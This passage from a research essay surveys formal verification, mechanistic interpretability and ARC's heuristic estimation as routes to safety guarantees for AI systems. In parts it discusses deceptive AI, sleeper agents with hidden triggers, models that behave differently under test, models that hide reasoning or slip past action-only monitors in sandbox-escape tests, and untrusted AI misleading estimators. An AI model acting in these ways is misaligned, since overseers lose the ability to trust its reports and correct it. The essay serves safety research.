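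A bound for a fixed prompt is stronger, because the attacker doesn't control the model's random draws. But the attacker can send the prompt repeatedly, and if each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million attempts will probably produce at least one success. The company also doesn't know in advance which prompt the attacker will use. It could test each prompt as it arrives, but it would have to sample about 5.3 million replies for each prompt to establish a limit of one in a million at 99% confidence.

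A worst-case proof avoids these problems for every prompt in the set it covers. Its usefulness then depends on how large the model can be and how many real prompts the set contains.

### The largest models with worst-case guarantees

GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, appears to be the largest language model for which researchers have clearly reported a worst-case guarantee about the final output. Zhang and colleagues certify that the model's most likely next token, out of 50,257, stays the same under any sufficiently small change to a prompt's embeddings. They know of no earlier end-to-end verification of a language model this large.

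Zhang and colleagues use a more flexible kind of zonotope whose terms can include products of symbols, so their method can record that x times x is a square. Passing this shape through the network one layer at a time produces too many terms after a single layer, so they approximate a whole stack of layers with one linear formula, much as a tangent approximates a curve near a point. They then add an allowance for the difference between the formula and the network.

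The guarantee is sound only if this allowance is at least as large as the biggest difference anywhere in the region. Zhang and colleagues have a formula that ensures this, but it is extremely conservative. On a small test model, the difference they estimated by sampling was at most 1.33% of what the formula allowed. For GPT-2 they therefore use the sampled estimate multiplied by a safety factor of two, but a larger difference could lie between the samples. They searched for violations in 450 cases across GPT-2 and a smaller model and found none. The results for GPT-2's output are therefore good evidence of stability, but not proofs of the kind a sound verifier requires.

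The region is also tiny. Zhang and colleagues mostly consider changes of 0.002 or less to each embedding value. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the smallest change that swapping one token for another would make, so the region contains no other text. For an attacker who can only type, the certificate covers a single prompt, and running the model once on that prompt would show its most likely next token. The certificate adds information only about disturbances to the numbers inside the computer. The researchers also tried GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters. They report certifying 41.1% of cases, although, judging by searches for violations, as many as 90.9% might be certifiable. Each case took about 45 minutes.

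Other researchers use more realistic regions or larger models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes its input sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and chooses its regions to match where the model operates. It analyses GPT-2 and other open-weight models one transformer block at a time, taking about 1.4 minutes per block for each sentence. Its bounds therefore apply to parts of the model rather than its replies. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT (2026), which Duong, Le and Nguyen present as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

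Zhang and colleagues proved some of their results for GPT-2 small without sampling. These results concern attention heads in the model's first layer, each of which carries out a separate attention calculation. Earlier researchers had identified two of these heads as ones that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences in which a name appears twice. For one head, they proved in all 60 sentences that changing each embedding value by up to 0.0005 doesn't change which token receives the most attention. For the other head, they could prove this in only one sentence. At 0.001, the proof succeeded for the first head in 57 sentences, and at 0.002 it failed for both heads. The successful proofs are sound and describe the internal computation of a real language model, but they don't limit what the model writes.

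## Does understanding a network's internal mechanism make a proof possible?

General-purpose verifiers work from a network's weights without an explanation of how the network uses them. People who prove things about ordinary machines usually have such an explanation. For example, an engineer who knows how an adding circuit works can check it one column at a time. If mechanistic interpretability could explain a trained network equally well, the explanation might similarly shorten proofs about the network.

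In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network's internal mechanism makes a proof possible, using a network small enough to reverse-engineer completely. They looked for compact proofs, which are much shorter than a proof that checks every input.

### The largest of four numbers

The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. It is a transformer with a single attention layer, no ReLUs and about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting weights. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, and on average the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of them.

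All the networks use much the same method. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by one. Because the shares of attention depend exponentially on the scores, 41 gets about 3.4 times the share of 40 and about 480 times the share of 36. Each number in the list then raises its own score as a possible answer, in proportion to its share of attention. The largest number gets the largest share, so the network usually gives it as the answer.

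Two other influences matter little: the order of the numbers, and a direct route from the last number to the answer that bypasses attention. When the researchers removed the effect of order on attention, average accuracy rose slightly, to 99.93%. These influences could still matter when the decision is close. In the list 40, 40, 40, 41, for example, the 41 gets only about 53% of the attention at the average rate, and the three 40s share the rest.

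### Turning the mechanism into a shorter proof

Each proof establishes a lower limit on a network's accuracy, and it has two parts. The first is a written argument that a program, given any weights for a network of this design, returns a number no higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is a run of that program on a particular network's weights. The number of arithmetic operations in the run measures the proof's length. The time people spend studying the network doesn't count toward the length, because nobody has to repeat that work to check the proof.

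Gross and colleagues compared 102 such programs. The longest gives the exact accuracy by trying every list, which takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. This is feasible for lists of four numbers, but each extra number multiplies the count of possible lists by 64, so lists of 20 numbers would take more than 10⁴³ operations.

The next program, called the cubic proof because its cost grows with the cube of the range of numbers, uses the fact that the network's output is a weighted average. Consider the list 50, 20, 10, 30 and some wrong answer. Let sᵢ be the attention score of the i-th number, vᵢ the amount by which that number favours the wrong answer over the right one, and d the effect of the direct route from the last number. If we ignore the order of the numbers, the network prefers the right answer exactly when

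$$\sum_i e^{s_i}\,(d + v_i) < 0$$

Each number in the list adds one term to this sum, so the sum for 50, 20, 10, 30 is halfway between the sums for 50, 20, 20, 30 and 50, 10, 10, 30. If both of those are negative, so is the one in between. The program therefore needs to check only lists that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, which leaves fewer than 200,000 cases. It assumes the numbers are in the least favourable order. It also reuses intermediate results, so it needs only about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million. It certifies 95.3% accuracy on average.

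Still shorter proofs use more of the mechanism to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Numbers well below the largest get very little attention, whatever the last number is, so a program can treat them as one group and assume that the list contains the most harmful of them. It can also use a single worst-case value for the effect of the direct route, instead of calculating the effect for every pair of numbers. These sub-cubic proofs take about 2²¹ operations, or 2 million, and the best of them certifies 70.2% accuracy on average.

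The limit a program can prove depends heavily on how it combines these worst cases. Suppose that one part of the network contributes 10 when the largest number is odd and 0 when it is even, and another contributes about 0 when it is odd and about 10 when it is even, give or take 1. The total is always at least 9. But adding the lowest values of the two parts, 0 and −1, gives a lower limit of −1. This is too low because the 0 occurs only when the number is even and the −1 only when it is odd. Moving the second part's average for each case into the first part before taking the lowest values gives the correct limit of 9. Without this trick, the best sub-cubic proof certifies only 34.9%.

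Understanding the mechanism clearly shortens the proof. Someone who knew nothing about it could still certify 70% accuracy by trying about 70% of the lists, but this would take roughly 50 million times as many operations as the sub-cubic proof. Gross and colleagues also find that shorter proofs leave less of the network unexplained, and that proofs of the same length certify higher accuracy when the explanation fits the network better.

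A limit on average accuracy is still an odd thing to prove about this network, because testing establishes it so easily. A random sample of 10,000 lists would typically contain about eight errors, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that accuracy is above 99.8%. Proofs are more valuable for rare failures that an attacker could look for. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview by Filan (2025), Gross says that the same method extends easily to statements about such failures, because it already finds the worst result within each group of inputs, but that the limits might be much worse. The cubic proof leaves about 790,000 lists uncertified, while the networks get only about 13,000 wrong.

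### Errors without structure

The shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation they rely on isn't exact. For example, it describes attention as depending only on the size of each number. This is nearly true, since that pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one in the table of attention scores. The rest looks like noise, and the researchers call the resulting error structureless because they have no explanation of it shorter than the remaining values themselves.

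A proof can't assume that the unexplained parts of a network's computation will cancel out, even though they tend to. Suppose that a unit adds up 1,000 unexplained terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 0.3. But unless the proof can rule out the case where all the signs agree, it has to allow for a total of 10, about 32 times as much. If the next layer adds up 1,000 such totals, the gap grows by another factor of 32. After ten layers, the worst case is about 10¹⁵ times the typical one. Anyone can calculate how the errors combine for a particular input, but a compact proof is supposed to avoid doing so for every input.

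This happened even in the one-layer network, because its attention scores come from multiplying several grids of weights. The slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) give an example in which the unexplained parts of four grids combine to an error of about 1.8. Bounding the product one grid at a time gives a limit of about 97, which is sound but too loose to be useful. When Gross and colleagues used only a standard matrix approximation for the direct route, the certified accuracy dropped to 0.0003%, or about 57 lists out of 16.8 million.

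In the interview, Gross says that he has not met a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, and suggests changing the networks. Further training could suppress noise that serves no purpose. But some of what looks like noise in one calculation is useful in another, so training can't remove all of it. Training might instead arrange the different signals in a regular pattern whose overlaps are easy to bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists as forthcoming a paper by Jaburi, Gross and two others on training networks to match their interpretation. The resulting proof would apply to the altered network, which may perform worse than the original. Another option is to replace worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones, but the result would no longer be a proof.

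*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* speculates that often no short explanation exists for why errors don't build up across layers. If so, better interpretability tools would not solve the problem, because there would be no short explanation to find.

### When the explanation is wrong

A compact proof can also test whether researchers have understood a network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible rearrangements, the network has to name the one that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second. Two earlier groups had published explanations of how such networks work, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the two explanations as mutually inconsistent.

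Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed and used it to build a verifier. The verifier uses the explanation to construct an idealised network. This network is so symmetrical that its right answer leads by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so one run is enough to find it. The verifier then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right.

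This method is sound even if the explanation is false. A bad explanation produces an idealised network unlike the real one, and the verifier then certifies little or nothing. This is useful if the explanation comes from an AI system that people don't trust.

The researchers trained 100 networks. Their verifier certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. For roughly half the networks, it certified nothing. Many of those networks turned out to depart from the explanation, for instance by leaving out some of the terms it requires. A verifier based on one of the earlier explanations certified nothing for any network.

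Interpretability researchers usually test an explanation by altering parts of a network and checking whether the output changes as expected. Wu and colleagues repeated a test from one of the earlier groups on a network for which that group's explanation can't be right, and the results still pointed in the same direction as those that had seemed to support the explanation. Compact proofs provide stronger positive evidence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof is weaker evidence against an explanation, because the problem may be how the researchers turned the explanation into a calculation.

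These networks had the same design and task and differed only in their random starting weights. Yet an explanation that supported a proof for one network often failed for another. A developer who retrains a model may therefore need to work out a new explanation from the beginning.

### Proving that a circuit matches the network

Automated tools can search for the circuit that carries out a task, but they usually check a candidate on only a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces this check with a proof. The method pairs the full network with a copy in which everything outside the circuit is held at fixed values, and gives both the same input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a small region. The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one part at a time, keeping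 each removal only if the proof succeeds.

The experiments used small image classifiers. Among the circuits found by sampling, 46.5% matched the network throughout the region for CIFAR-10 photographs, 19.2% for handwritten digits, and 9.5% for a network that guides aircraft on taxiways. All the circuits found with the verifier matched, by construction, and they were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10 they averaged 19 parts instead of 16, but each search took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

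These results are a good reason to distrust circuits that researchers have checked only on samples. But a proof that a circuit gives the same output as the network doesn't establish that the network reasons as the circuit does. A toy example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* shows the difference, though the paper uses it to define what makes a circuit minimal. The network has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. One part holds b, two hold a, two hold 1 only when a and b differ, and one always holds 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of parts hold 1. Each matching pair cancels, so the output is always b.

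A circuit that contains only the part holding b matches the network's output for every input. So does a circuit made of one part that holds a and one that records whether a and b differ. Only the second circuit uses a. If a were the applicant's gender in a loan decision, someone could present either circuit, with a valid proof, as the explanation of the network. Choosing the smaller circuit would not solve this problem, because the full network performs both calculations.

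The output itself doesn't depend on a at all, and a verifier can prove that without mentioning circuits.

### Larger language models

People wrote the proofs about the four-number and rearrangement networks by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to generate them automatically. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the numbers in all of a model's layers as combinations of a few features, which people can often interpret. If the description were perfect, a proof could work with the features instead of running the whole model. Since it isn't, the proof has to follow the error from layer to layer:

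$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

Here ε is the upper bound on the error after a layer, K is the most the layer can magnify a difference, and δ is the error the layer adds. Much of the added error comes from interacting features, whose joint effect isn't the sum of their separate effects.

The experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The strongest feature at a unit accounted for only 30% of the total activity, averaged over units, layers and inputs. Training the crosscoder differently raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, which would make the interactions easier to bound. The method gives informative bounds within a single layer of this model, but not for the model as a whole. *Interactions between crosscoder features* concludes that the procedure is "not yet practically applicable to large models".

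*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) approximates a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, with a simpler mathematical system and sets an upper limit on the resulting error. The classical limit allows for any input signal of a given size. The signals that attention produced at the point under study varied mainly in about 11 of 4,096 possible directions, so a limit tailored to the observed signals can be much tighter. The tighter limit may be good enough for describing ordinary use, but an attacker would look for a text that pushes the signal in one of the other directions, for which that limit makes little allowance.

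Most interpretability work on large models doesn't aim at proof. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, which contains the addition example, Anthropic acknowledged that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts. People needed a few hours to understand what it did capture for a prompt of a few dozen words. Each such explanation covers a single prompt, but a compact proof needs one that covers whole classes of prompts and accounts for all the computation the method missed.

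Some leading researchers have stopped aiming for complete explanations. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability is unlikely to give highly reliable assurance about advanced systems, though it can be one useful safeguard among several. Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team described its move from ambitious reverse engineering to practical problems whose solutions it can test. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, doubts that compact proofs will scale. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal".

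AI systems could change this by doing the explaining. Gross points out that an AI rewarded for plausible explanations might learn to produce ones that only sound right, whereas a short proof with a tight limit is much harder to fake. People would only need to check the proof, not follow the explanation. AI systems have become good enough at mathematics to make this a serious possibility. But it would not help with true properties that have no short proof, and someone would still have to decide what the AI should prove.

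### What would a theorem about thinking say?

The proofs about the four-number network and the rearrangement networks use an understanding of how each network works to prove something about its outputs. If a guarantee must cover an AI system's reasoning, more is needed, because the theorem itself would have to describe the mechanism.

For some simple mechanisms, researchers can write such a theorem. Zhang and colleagues proved statements about which word an attention head in GPT-2 attends to most. These statements have an exact meaning because they compare numbers that the network computes. But a head's label can imply more than the theorem proves. Zhang and colleagues tested two heads that earlier researchers had labelled as detectors of repeated words. One attended most to the repetition in all 60 test sentences, but the other did so in only 36.

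Deception is much harder to define. Suppose that the specification is that an assistant never deceives its user. For every input x in X and every statement s, it might read

$$\neg\big(\mathrm{Says}(x, s) \wedge \mathrm{Disbelieves}(x, s) \wedge \mathrm{Intends}(x, s)\big)$$

The property to be proved is that the assistant never asserts something it believes to be false in order to make the user believe it. The assertion concerns the network's output, but the belief and the aim concern its internal numbers, or activations, and each needs a formula that takes those numbers and returns true or false. No formula for either is generally accepted. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of deception, but these start from an agent's beliefs and aims, so applying one to a network requires knowing which of its activations are beliefs and aims.

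An obvious approach is to learn the formula from examples. Researchers record a model's activations when it lies and when it is honest, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. The simplest probe classifies the model as lying when a weighted sum of the activations is above a threshold. A verifier could then try to prove that the sum stays below the threshold for every input in X, using the same methods as for any other output.

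Such a theorem would be about the probe's output, which might not track actual deception. A probe trained on crude lies might miss subtle ones, or it might respond to the topic of lying and flag a model that is writing a novel about a fraudster. If the probe never reported deception, the theorem would hold for every network, including one that lies all the time. People can only find out whether a probe detects real deception by testing it on cases where they already know the answer. Even with a rigorous proof, the guarantee would therefore depend on those tests and share their weaknesses.

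The box drawn around known toxic texts for the Llama toxicity classifier missed most new toxic texts. Deception is probably harder to capture, because people can recognise toxic language by reading it, while a lie and an honest mistake can be the same sentence. A system that learned to avoid detection during training would also make its lies as unlike the known examples as possible.

Another difficulty is that an intention could be spread over thousands of steps without being recognisable in any one of them. A language model computes new activations at each step, which produces one token, and an agent may work for hours, writing notes that it reads later. Theorems about a single step, like those of Zhang and colleagues, would not cover such an intention.

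Some rules that seem to be about thinking don't need a formula for belief or intention. For example, noninterference expresses the rule "The assistant must not take the customer's record into account" by comparing outputs, so nobody has to identify the activations that represent the record. The loan example works in the same way. A rule does need such a formula when identical outputs can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on why the system produced them.

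For those rules, interpretability can still provide evidence. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports preliminary signs that features interact unusually in sleeper agents, models that researchers trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger. A tool that raises an alarm in such cases would be useful even without a theorem behind it, but the absence of an alarm would not guarantee that a model follows the rules.

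### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning in readable text before they answer. This seems to avoid the problem of defining beliefs and intentions in terms of activations. A specification could require that the written reasoning never contain a plan to break a rule, and a monitor could check each transcript.

However, a model's written reasoning is itself output, and the computation that produces its answer need not follow that reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked. Even a proof that no transcript contains a forbidden plan would not rule out a model forming one without writing it down.

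This also reduces what people can learn from a transcript that shows no plan to break a rule. Suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has such a plan. If models with such plans write them down 90% of the time, a transcript without one lowers the chance to about 0.1%. If they write them down only half the time, it lowers the chance to about 0.5%. A transcript that contains such a plan is a strong warning in either case.

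Reading transcripts is still worthwhile. In the institute's tests, when researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

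## Can a mechanistic estimate do the work of a proof?

A compact proof has to allow for the worst case in any part of a network that it can't explain. ARC proposes to give up the proof and use the typical case instead. Its researchers still want to compute their answer from the network's weights, but they assume that the unexplained parts are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. The result is a heuristic estimate, which ARC now usually calls a mechanistic estimate.

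### The presumption of independence

If two safety checks each miss one bad action in 1,000 and their misses are unrelated, only one bad action in a million will get past both, as with Dalrymple and colleagues' pair of detectors. Someone who knows only the two rates can't prove a limit below one in 1,000, because the checks might miss the same actions. A heuristic estimate starts by assuming the misses are unrelated, which gives one in a million.

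Now suppose that someone studies the checks and finds that both rely on the same component, which fails on one bad action in 2,000 and makes both checks miss it. That accounts for half of each check's misses. If the other misses are still presumed unrelated, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{1}{2{,}000} + \frac{1}{2{,}000} \times \frac{1}{2{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

This is 500 times the original estimate. The provable limit is still one in 1,000, because the remaining misses might coincide too.

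Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, point out that mathematicians often reason this way. A random number below a large number N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, both are true with probability about 1/(ln N)², which implies infinitely many such pairs. Nobody had proved this by 2022. Accounting for known connections, such as x + 2 being odd whenever x is, raises the estimated number of pairs by about 30%.

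The same reasoning fails for x and x + 1. It gives a probability of 1 that both numbers are prime in infinitely many of these pairs, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. As Christiano and colleagues explain, the probabilities in these estimates account for chance but not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection.

A heuristic estimator always gives a best guess and revises it as people supply more arguments, whereas a proof verifier gives no result until it receives a valid proof. Christiano and colleagues list properties that a good estimator should have, such as consistency with whatever has been proved, and they knew of no estimator that had them all. Their own candidate can return impossible answers. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the covariance is 0.9 for X and Y and for Y and Z. If the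 covariance of X and Z is unknown, the method sets it to zero, and the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² comes out as −1.2, although a square can't be negative. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator's errors should not be predictable from the arguments it already has.

### What the estimates are for

One purpose of a mechanistic estimate is to predict the probability of failures too rare to appear in tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, describes a hypothetical catastrophe detector that flags an output only when three conditions hold. If each condition has a one-in-a-million chance of holding, and the structure of the system gives reason to treat them as independent, the estimated chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that rate directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough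 for a rough estimate of the three separate rates. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate, even if nobody had ever seen it fail.

People would not need to understand the explanation behind such an estimate. ARC expects a program to use the explanation, which would be written in a formal language and might be as long and as hard to read as the network itself.

Another purpose is to detect when a model produces ordinary behaviour for an unusual reason. The email assistant might normally withhold a record because the recipient is an outsider, but withhold it in one case because the message looks like a test. A detector could flag that case, even though the output is the same, without a mathematical definition of deception. Former ARC researcher David Matolcsi explains in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that ARC chose these two tasks partly to make precise what counts as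 having explained a model. There has been little progress on building such a detector. Mike Winer, who works at ARC, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that he can't begin to articulate how it would work and that the idea is mostly on hold.

### Rare outputs in small transformers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested early methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular token as the most likely next one. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, including hexadecimal characters, English words and Python code. They picked tokens with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion runs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, usually too few for the token to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

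One method relied on the presumption of independence. It split the numbers the model computes just before its output into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. It could then pair the first part from any run with the second part from any other, turning 65,536 real samples into as many as 4.3 billion artificial ones.

This method beat ordinary sampling but lost to importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to produce the token and then gives them less weight to compensate. For example, suppose a word appears in one input in 100,000 and tends to trigger the token. Importance sampling might put the word in a tenth of its inputs and count each of those as one ten-thousandth of an input. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) returns to the same task with a method that approaches a rare event through intermediate steps, so that, for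 example, nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each lead to an event with a one-in-a-billion chance.

Searching for inputs that produce a given output fails when those inputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the output as random immediately gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. A dangerous trigger might be equally hard to find, which is a good reason to pursue such estimates even though they did worse in this comparison. But Nazeri and colleagues object that none of these estimates comes with a guarantee of accuracy.

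### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that every network has a short explanation from which a program could estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling, using the same amount of computation. The estimate has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not fully defined. Winer's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

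Suppose a network has a million possible inputs, an initial analysis suggests an average output of 0, and the first 100 inputs tried all give 1. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate gives 0.0001, because it keeps the initial estimate of 0 for every unchecked input until someone explains the pattern. This is a sensible precaution with a system that might behave differently when it detects a test, though it looks perverse for most networks.

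*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that beats sampling on networks with random weights. The method uses the averages, spreads and correlations of the values in one layer to calculate those in the next, without running any inputs through the network. It ignores relationships that involve more than a chosen number of units. For a single ReLU whose input follows a standard bell curve, a formula gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

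The networks were 256 units wide. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

The method did especially well on rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a unit's input would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,700 samples. The typical error stayed under 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000. The method beat all the alternatives they tried until the events were almost 100 times rarer than that.

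They also proved a theorem about random networks of a fixed depth. If the width is large enough and the required error small enough, the method reaches a given average accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The theorem covers networks that use polynomials in place of ReLU, and it bounds the error only on average across networks. If the average squared error is at most ε², up to 1% of random networks could still have an error above 10ε. Training doesn't pick networks at random, so a trained network could easily be one of these exceptions.

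### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

The results for trained networks are much weaker. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of the three that it analyses in detail has ten weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It decides by the sign of

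$$a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions contains the pair. In four of the regions the network is always right. In the other two it would be always right if the coefficients were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore gets a thin sliver of pairs wrong, and geometry puts its share at

$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2{,}048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

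This estimate is very close to the measured error rate and took only a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also measures whether such an explanation is complete. It adds up the surprise, in bits, of the facts that had to be checked for the explanation. Checking the sign of one weight, for example, adds one bit. The explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the amount of selection used to find the network in training. The total here is about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly low enough.

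ARC believes that it more or less fully understands another network, which has 32 weights. The next one has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers have not fully explained it, but they worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do. Several of these track the largest number so far with one entry left out, which is useful because leaving out the largest entry gives the second largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they could not match most of the trained network's units to units in their own. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network and most of the other larger ones in the collection. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Jacob Hilton of ARC still described that goal as surprisingly difficult.

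To match sampling, a mechanistic estimate has to be more accurate than the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues had to be. But matching sampling is not enough to reveal very rare failures, because sampling misses them too. ARC expects that a method that matches sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit. So far, ARC's methods beat sampling on some random networks but struggle to match it on trained networks with a few hundred weights.

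### Connections that the estimate misses

An estimate can be badly wrong with nothing to indicate the error, as with the neighbouring primes. Tests can expose some of these errors. In the example of the two safety checks that share a component, if we tested 10,000 bad actions, about five would probably get past both checks, while the original estimate of one in a million predicts none. But if the estimate is 10⁻¹⁸ and the true rate is one in a billion, no practical test will reveal the difference.

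Winer accepts that estimates based on such assumptions can perform terribly. ARC replies that an assumption of independence always fails for a reason, and that adding this reason to the estimator repairs the estimate. In *returning to arc* (2026), Paul Christiano, who now leads ARC again, argues that people have eventually been able to explain essentially every surprising result of a computation in mathematics and physics. This is some evidence that explanations exist. It is less helpful to someone who has to decide today whether to use a system, because they can't tell from the estimate whether a reason is missing.

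Someone could also hide the reason deliberately. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them would be hopeless. Winer says that ARC plans to avoid this by watching training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. That might work for a developer, but a company that has only the finished weights couldn't do it. Winer also admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and says that continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

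Even a correct estimate of the chance of catastrophe could miss a real danger. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi discusses an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. Any set of test inputs that people can describe in advance would almost never include those factors, so the chance of catastrophe would correctly be estimated as extremely low. But the AI would misbehave once someone published the factors. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges this problem and that he knows of no proposed solution.

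An estimate made from a network's weights can miss correlations in the inputs the network will receive. Matolcsi imagines a model that fails on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once. If each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000 and the three are independent, the chance of all three is 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may often be untrue as well, and the weights need not contain information about that. ARC's usual answer is that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows". Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, still can't explain what this means. Winer's clearer answer is that people can safely learn about ordinary inputs from samples because nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to fool them. This is reasonable for ordinary use, but not when attackers choose the inputs.

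Training against an estimate creates a further risk. A model can lower its estimated chance of catastrophe by becoming safer or by changing in ways the estimator misses, and training rewards both. ARC takes these criticisms seriously, and its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand them.

### What kind of assurance would this be?

Even a good heuristic estimate would lack the main advantage of a proof, which is that people can check it without trusting whoever supplied it. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with three unknown numbers, each either 1 or −1. The best initial guess for their total is 0. If the numbers are really 1, −1 and −1, someone who proves only that the first is 1 moves the estimate to 1, further from the true total of −1, even though the argument is valid. Anyone who can choose which facts to reveal, including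 an untrusted AI, can usually mislead an estimator in this way.

ARC proposes producing the explanation with a separate algorithm that runs alongside training. *Competing with sampling* doesn't require the explanation to be verifiable, because the algorithm would be accurate on average over the random choices made in training. A regulator would therefore have to trust the developer's record of training or repeat the work. ARC hopes that finding the explanation would take no more computation than training the model, which would still be a great deal for the largest models.

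Cryptography also relies on unproved assumptions, but only on a few, which experts have attacked for decades. An estimate for a large network would involve a vast number of assumptions specific to that network, most of which nobody would have tested. Such an estimate is also a best guess, not the kind of sound bound that Dalrymple and colleagues accept as a guarantee.

An estimate would be most useful when it is high, because researchers would then know that a failure is likely and could look for one. Finding one would confirm that the system can fail. A low estimate would be a better reason for confidence than clean tests alone, provided that the method had a good record on similar networks. No such record exists for large trained models. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve its methods, with a prize pool of at least $100,000. The warm-up round uses random networks with eight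 hidden layers because the current methods break down as depth grows, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. AIcrowd's contest page, *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems that are broadly better than people make its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

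## Are there systems for which the needed proof does not exist or cannot be found?

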